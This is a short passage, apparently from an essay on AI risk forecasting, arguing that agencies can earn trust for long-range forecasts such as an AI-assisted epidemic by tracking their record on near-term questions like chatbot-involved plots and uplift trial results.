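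Most of those forecasts concerned events such as elections and border clashes, which happen often enough for mistakes to show up. An agency might wait decades to learn whether its forecast of an AI-assisted epidemic was right. Its analysts could still forecast things that will be known within a year, such as how many new plots will involve chatbots, whether the next uplift trial will find an effect, or how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. Their record on those questions would give ministers some reason to trust their epidemic forecast, or to discount their next warning if they keep overestimating.
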